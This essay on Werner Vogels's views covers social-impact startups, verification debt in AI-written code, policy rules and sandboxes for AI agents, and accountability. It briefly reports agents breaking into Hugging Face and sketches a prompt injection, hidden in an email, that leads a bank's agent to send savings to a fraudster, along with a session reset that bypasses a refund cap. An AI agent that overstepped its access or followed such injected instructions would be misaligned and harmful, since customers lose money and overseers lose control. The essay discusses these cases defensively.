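HARA trains villagers to record each farmer's identity and crops and to measure her land with a phone. If a bank would earn $10 on a small loan but spend $12 checking the farmer, it would turn her down, however reliable she is. Ashoka's *Regi Wahyu* (2018), a profile of HARA's founder, says that HARA's data cost banks nearly 40% less than collecting their own. At that saving, the check would cost about $7 and the loan would be worth offering.

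HARA at first paid its field agents for each data point, which led to "massive fraud", Wahyu said in Inclusive Business Action Network's *HARA*, an interview from September 2021. The company switched to giving agents a share of its revenue, which Wahyu said worked much better. Agents now had less reason to invent farmers, because they earned money only when a farmer bought or sold something.

By then HARA worked with 35,000 women farmers, up from 6,000 farmers in 2018. Wahyu said the women's own income was rising by 86% a year and their families' income by 35%. These are the company's figures, and without a comparison group there's no way to tell how much of the rise came from HARA rather than a good harvest or higher maize prices. HARA expected $1 million in revenue in 2021, and farmers received half of its revenue, which comes to about $14 each. Any large rise in their income must therefore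 have come mostly from other sources, such as better harvests and cheaper loans.

It is unclear whether HARA still serves farmers. Little public evidence of its work has appeared since that interview, but neither has any report that it closed. People still trade about $2,600 of its crypto token a day, according to CoinGecko's *Hara*, but that trading could continue even if HARA had stopped working with farmers.

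### Can doing good be profitable?

Vogels said in 2025 that doing good "can be profitable". He was talking about Grupo AJE, a drinks company that supports communities along the Amazon River so that young people have a reason to stay. One profitable example is enough to make that claim true, but builders need to know how often doing good is profitable when the people they want to help have very little money.

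KOKO is evidence against relying on it. In 2024 its British subsidiary's turnover rose from £1.8 million to £39.8 million, but it still lost £14.0 million, according to TechCabal's *KOKO Networks’ UK carbon arm hit $50.5 million revenue* (2026). Its accumulated losses were £104.6 million. The subsidiary was only the part of KOKO that sold carbon credits, and its directors had expected higher prices once Kenya gave its approval. But in Down To Earth's *Kenya’s latest carbon credit crackdown reveals questionable practices, players’ sneaky ways*, a commentator named Kemibaro said that KOKO could not have made a profit from its customers alone, and that carbon revenue "was the business".

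HARA did better, though on a much smaller scale. Wahyu said its cash flow had been positive since 2019, though it also had venture capital and a grant from the Australian government. Banks had reason to pay for HARA's data because it brought them new borrowers, whereas airlines would have bought KOKO's credits only because of an international rule, and only with Kenya's permission.

When users can't cover the cost, someone else has to keep paying, and a builder should find out early what could make that payer stop. Rwanda's ministry doesn't need to make a profit, so for some of these problems a public service may be a better model than a start-up.

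### Misuse, and harm without misuse

Vogels calls himself a techno-optimist. In its introduction to his predictions for 2027, Amazon says he also acknowledges that people can use technology maliciously and that organisations need to prepare for this. His main answer there is technical. He predicts that companies will use AI agents to attack their own software before criminals do.

That is sensible, but it only addresses people who set out to do harm. KOKO's customers lost their fuel without any attack. Amazon also reports his prediction that by about 2030 people will routinely use brain interfaces that don't require surgery. Better security would help if a criminal tried to steal the signals from such a device. But an employer might also have staff sign a consent form and wear one so that it can measure their attention, and security testing would not identify that as a problem.

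The main objection to Vogels's examples concerns how he and AWS choose them. Marketing-Interactive's *Indonesian blockchain company HARA gets limelight in AWS' content push* cites an AWS statement that the series would showcase companies using AWS to improve people's lives. The founders are AWS customers, and the series is partly advertising. It can show that good projects exist but not how often such projects fail, and it leaves out ordinary products and Amazon's own conduct.

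In late November 2025, days before Vogels's last keynote, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter through the group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. They argued that the company was rushing into AI at the expense of the climate, jobs and democracy. They asked Amazon to run all its data centres on clean energy, give ordinary employees a say in how it uses AI, and keep its AI out of violence, surveillance and mass deportation. Amazon replied that it was still committed to reaching net-zero carbon emissions by 2040.

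The signatories were a small fraction of Amazon's roughly 350,000 corporate staff, so the letter doesn't show what most employees think. A climate target for 2040 also doesn't address the demands about surveillance or giving employees a say. Vogels tells builders to ask whom a project helps and what it does to everyone else, and the employees asked the same of Amazon. They signed anonymously, which suggests that they saw some risk in asking.

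## Answering for AI-written code and AI agents

The 2006 rule was based on the assumption that the people who run a program also wrote it. With AI coding tools, a developer can release code that nobody wrote by hand and perhaps nobody has read. Vogels said in his last keynote that this does not change who is responsible. "The work is yours, not that of the tools," he told developers, according to Kazuya's transcript. He gave the example of a developer in healthcare or finance whose AI-generated code breaks a regulation, and said that developer can't plead ignorance to the regulator.

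This is hard to dispute, since a bank that breaks a rule has broken it whichever tool wrote the code. Most of Vogels's advice is about the harder question of what a developer must do before she can honestly answer for code she didn't write.

### Verification debt

Developers come to understand code as they write it, but when AI generates the code, they have to read it afterwards to understand it. AI can generate code much faster than developers can read it carefully, so software can move towards release before anyone has checked what it does. Vogels calls this gap "verification debt" and said it was one of the two main problems developers raise with him. The other is hallucination, where a model produces a confident-sounding design that is wrong for the system or relies on settings that don't exist.

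Suppose five developers used to write 4,000 lines of code a week and now generate 12,000 with an AI tool (the figures are invented). Each spends eight hours a week on review and can carefully read 200 lines an hour, so together they review 8,000 lines a week. The other 4,000 go unread. After ten weeks the system contains 40,000 lines that nobody on the team understands. Reading them would take all of the team's review time for five weeks, during which the tool would generate another 60,000.

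The team can avoid this if each developer reviews for twelve hours a week instead of eight. They should have the time because they no longer write much code by hand. They could also hold back unread code and release 8,000 lines a week, still twice as much as before. A team therefore builds up verification debt by spending the time AI saves on generating more code instead of reviewing it. Vogels expects developers to write less and review more, but he gave no figures for how much unread code companies release now.

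The debt also weakens the feedback loop behind the 2006 rule, which relies on the engineer on call knowing the code. If a fault is in those 40,000 lines, she will be reading them for the first time. An AI tool can explain them to her, but she has to check the explanation.

### Specifications, tests and proofs

Developers can spend less time reading AI-written code by deciding what the software should do before they generate it. Clare Liguori, a senior engineer on AWS's coding tool Kiro, explained this approach in the keynote. She said a short request for a trivia game has perhaps a million possible results, and the developer probably has only one in mind. Kiro therefore drafts the requirements, a design and a list of tasks, and the developer corrects these before Kiro writes code.

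Liguori's team used this method to add notifications that tell users when Kiro's agent needs their attention. The first draft of the design document proposed building a new notification system inside the agent's code. The developers noticed this and decided to build on functions that the underlying software already had. Liguori said they shipped the feature in roughly half the time, but this is the product team's own estimate for a single feature, and she described no comparison with another team. The story is better evidence for the smaller claim that a developer can spot a wrong design sooner in a short document than in thousands of lines of code.

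Code can fail to follow even a good specification. Tests check the code on chosen cases, while automated reasoning uses logic to prove that it meets its specification in every case the specification covers. Vogels said that Kiro can do this, and he discussed the subject again in WeAreDevelopers' video interview *Staying Curious in an AI World* (2026).

Suppose a regulation requires a bank to limit each customer to $10,000 in transfers a day. The bank's developers test transfers of $9,999 and $10,001, but miss a fault that appears only when two transfers arrive at the same instant. A proof that the code meets its specification could rule that fault out. But if a developer wrote "per account" in the specification instead of "per customer", the proof would still succeed, and a customer with three accounts could transfer $30,000. Somebody who knows the regulation therefore still has to read the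 specification, even though the proof saves the developer from reading all the code.

### Mechanisms instead of good intentions

None of these methods helps if developers skip them when busy. Vogels therefore wants companies to use mechanisms, built-in processes that work without depending on people's good intentions.

He illustrated this with a story about Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. In the company's early days, executives spent two days a year with customer service. Bezos sat beside a worker who predicted, before the caller spoke, that the customer would return a table. About 70% of those tables came back because a supplier packed them badly. Everyone at Amazon wanted customers to get undamaged tables, yet nothing had changed. Bezos then gave customer-service staff a button that made a product unavailable and set off an alarm for the people responsible for it. The button was modeled on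 Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker stop the production line when she finds a defect.

The button let the customer-service worker, who already knew about the tables, do something about them. The people who could act before had no pressing reason to, but once a table was off sale, it earned nothing until somebody dealt with the packaging. Vogels didn't say how far returns fell.

The team behind S3, AWS's storage service, uses a mechanism called a durability review when an engineer proposes a change that might put stored data at risk. The team pauses, writes the change down, lists every threat it can think of and works out how to protect the data from each. The kind of change triggers the review, so it doesn't depend on whether the engineer feels worried. It also makes sense to prioritize these changes for careful reading, because a restart can bring back a crashed server but not lost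 data.

Vogels also counts ordinary code review as a mechanism, and urges companies to have people review each other's code more. Senior engineers recognise problems they have seen before, while junior ones notice details that others miss and learn the craft. Code review only partly meets his own test for a mechanism, though, because a company can require a second engineer's approval before release but can't make her read the code. In the invented team, each developer's share has grown from 800 lines a week to 2,400. She may start approving whatever looks plausible, including AI's mistakes, which Vogels says look plausible.

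### Amazon's guideline for its engineers

In October 2026 Amazon revised its description of the software engineer's role. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) publishes the memo that explained the change to staff. The senior engineers who wrote it are certain that AI will be central to software engineering, and they tell colleagues to use it in their daily work as soon as possible. But they want Amazon to judge engineers by long-term outcomes, whatever tools they use.

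They also admit that Amazon has sometimes measured the use of AI tools or the number of code changes instead, and call such metrics "deeply flawed". An engineer could meet a target for AI use by running up costs, or a target for lines of code by adding code that nobody needs. Both would make verification debt worse, so the memo supports Vogels on this point.

Its remedy is weaker, because the engineers trust their colleagues' "strong ownership" to prevent these effects, which is a good intention in Vogels's sense. They concede that long-term outcomes are slow to appear and hard to measure. A developer who generates 12,000 lines this week will look productive long before anyone knows whether the code is good. The engineers also report that the flawed metrics still correlate well with results, so managers have a reason to keep using them.

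### Limits on what agents may do

A person can check generated code before release, but an AI agent may send an email or move money before anyone looks. In Shenzhen in October 2026, Vogels said that whoever develops an agent must answer for what it does, 钛媒体 reported. He argued that AI is a human creation with no independent will, so a person is ultimately responsible for every action it takes, even when somebody has left an agent to run and learn without controls.

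Vogels's conclusion is sounder than his reason for it. A dog clearly has a will of its own, yet most people blame the owner who lets it loose near a playground. Somebody likewise chose to release the AI agent and could have restricted it, so his rule holds even if AI systems turn out to have something like goals.

Builders can't plan for everything. Vogels acknowledged that some agents had recently acted in ways their builders hadn't foreseen. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He would restrict agents to actions that their builders have explicitly allowed.

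He recommends Dogwood, a language Amazon developed for writing such rules. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that the AI model proposes an action and a separate program accepts or rejects it. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the program refuses any action that no rule permits. So a malicious email might trick the model into proposing a bad transfer, but it can't rewrite the rules.

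The rules can also depend on what the agent did earlier. In AWS's example, an agent may sell shares only if it received approval for the same sale within the past hour. Strands Box, part of AWS's Strands toolkit for building agents, runs an agent in a closed environment under Dogwood rules. It is still in preview. A developer can use it to block uploads once the agent has read customer data. The agent holds only placeholders for its passwords to other services, and a gateway replaces them with the real ones.

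Suppose a shop's agent proposes 400 refunds a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take a person six hours and forty minutes. The shop instead lets the agent pay refunds of up to $50 and requires a person to approve larger ones. If 20 refunds a day are over $50, the reviewer can spend ten minutes on each and finish in half the time. The shop also caps the agent's total refunds at $10,000 a day, in case small mistakes add up.

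That cap could fail because Dogwood's record of past actions covers only one session, and the program that calls the service chooses the session's identifier. The total restarts at zero in each new session, so an agent running in five sessions could pay out $50,000. AWS warns customers about this. The shop would need to control who can open sessions or set a second cap in its payment system. Even then, no rule will catch a $45 refund to a fraudster if it looks like any other refund.

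钛媒体 also describes Strands Decider, a model that outputs whether an agent should take an action, along with a confidence level for that answer. Such a model might catch cases that fixed rules miss, but it can be wrong, so builders shouldn't treat it as a firm limit.

### Where human review wears out

Vogels said that when regulation or human life is involved, a person may need to review everything before an agent acts. More generally, he wants AI to help with work that people direct. He called this "AI in the human loop, not the other way around" in *Tech predictions for 2026 and beyond* (2025), a post on his blog All Things Distributed.

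*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer thinks the practice of having a person approve each AI decision is broken, because "humans are not terribly consistent" and review breaks down under repetition.

If that is right, Vogels's strictest advice could fail where it matters most. Suppose a hospital's agent proposes 300 actions a day, of which three are harmful, and a doctor must approve them all. If she catches 95% of the harmful ones, she lets one through about once a week. If repetition lowers that to 60%, she lets through more than one a day. Both rates are invented. The hospital would do better to write rules for everything it can decide in advance and have the doctor review only the few cases that need her judgement. It would then have to check the rules as carefully as it would have checked the actions.

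Vogels doesn't rely on people alone. The headline of his September 2026 interview with Spider's Web includes his warning that a machine must guard the machine.

### Software that attacks itself

Vogels takes the same approach to security. According to Amazon's summary of his predictions, an expert once needed weeks to turn a software flaw into an attack, but an attacker can now run hundreds of AI agents at once. He predicts that in 2027 organisations will have their own agents attack new software hundreds or thousands of times before release, and keep attacking it for as long as it runs. AWS already offers an early version of this, called Continuum, which looks for risks in customers' code and proves which ones an attacker could exploit.

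Without that proof, engineers could spend most of their time on false alarms. If the agents report 1,000 possible flaws, of which 50 are real, and engineers spend half an hour on each, 475 of their 500 hours will go to false alarms. Vellante argues that the value of such systems depends on proven findings and on safe, accurate repairs. If AI also writes the repairs, somebody has to review them, which may add to the team's verification debt. An agent that attacks a live system needs strict limits because it could take the service down or stray into somebody else's.

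### Developer, employer, model maker or regulator?

"Whoever builds it" often describes several people. Suppose a bank's agent sends a customer's savings to a fraudster after reading an instruction hidden in an email. Four parties could each have prevented the loss. The developer wrote a rule that allowed large transfers without approval. Her manager had given her two weeks and no second reviewer. The company that trained the model knew it sometimes followed hidden instructions, and the regulator had never asked for a test.

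Vogels speaks mainly to the developer, though in Shenzhen he also said that the people who deploy agents must set up controls. It is reasonable to start with the developer, since she may be the only person who knows that the rule is too broad. But if she can't delay the release, she is responsible for something she can't control, like on-call engineers whose managers leave them no time for repairs. Vogels's preference for mechanisms supports holding the bank responsible, because only the bank can require reviews and give its staff something like Bezos's button. The bank should therefore carry most of the responsibility, while the developer answers for working carefully and reporting the problems she finds.

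Neither of them can retrain the model. Vogels would like developers of AI models to publish their weights and training data so that customers can inspect them. That helps, but few banks could tell from a model's weights how it will react to a hidden instruction. The model's maker is better placed to test for this and to warn customers. Vogels's employer, Amazon, also sells the tools, and would benefit if customers took his rule that "the work is yours, not that of the tools" to mean that suppliers owe them nothing.

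Amazon itself gives model makers a larger duty. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the call, according to 李 (2026), in *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论*. Amazon responded that it saw no need to choose between progress and safety. It said companies should release models only when they are ready and safe to use, after rigorous testing, but it did not support a slowdown, as Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reported. In 凤凰网's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026), Amazon's spokesperson added that there would be risks unless the whole industry released models this way, and expected companies to work with governments on suitable protections.

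This gives regulators some role, whereas Nvidia's and Meta's chief executives said companies should assess and control the risks themselves. It doesn't specify who would decide that a model is ready. Amazon also has a large financial stake in the answer. 李 reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $20 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. A slowdown could delay some of that spending.

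In November, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and called for companies to be bold in deploying AI (Moore, 2026, *Get the foundation right*). A week later, he presented an agent strategy that focused on governance, security and being able to observe what agents do (Kelly, 2026, *Trust and security top of mind*).

Garman and Vogels agree that companies need controls in place before they give agents work, but Vogels puts more emphasis on stopping to learn before adopting AI. His best-known example of a mechanism, Bezos's button, is also an emergency brake. It took the tables off sale only after customers had received damaged ones, and an agent could make thousands of transfers before anyone pressed a button. This supports Garman's point that a brake isn't enough, though companies still need one.

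Vogels's remarks in Shenzhen about loss of control concerned the agents that companies build and deploy. 钛媒体 explains the need for Dogwood by saying that the more capable an agent is, the more serious the consequences if it gets out of control. The article doesn't report Vogels saying whether humanity could lose control of AI or whether AI companies should slow down. It ends by calling his advice to customers, such as setting up guardrails before letting agents act, a "deceleration list", but that phrase is the reporter's. Amazon has refused to back a slowdown, but that doesn't show what Vogels himself thinks.
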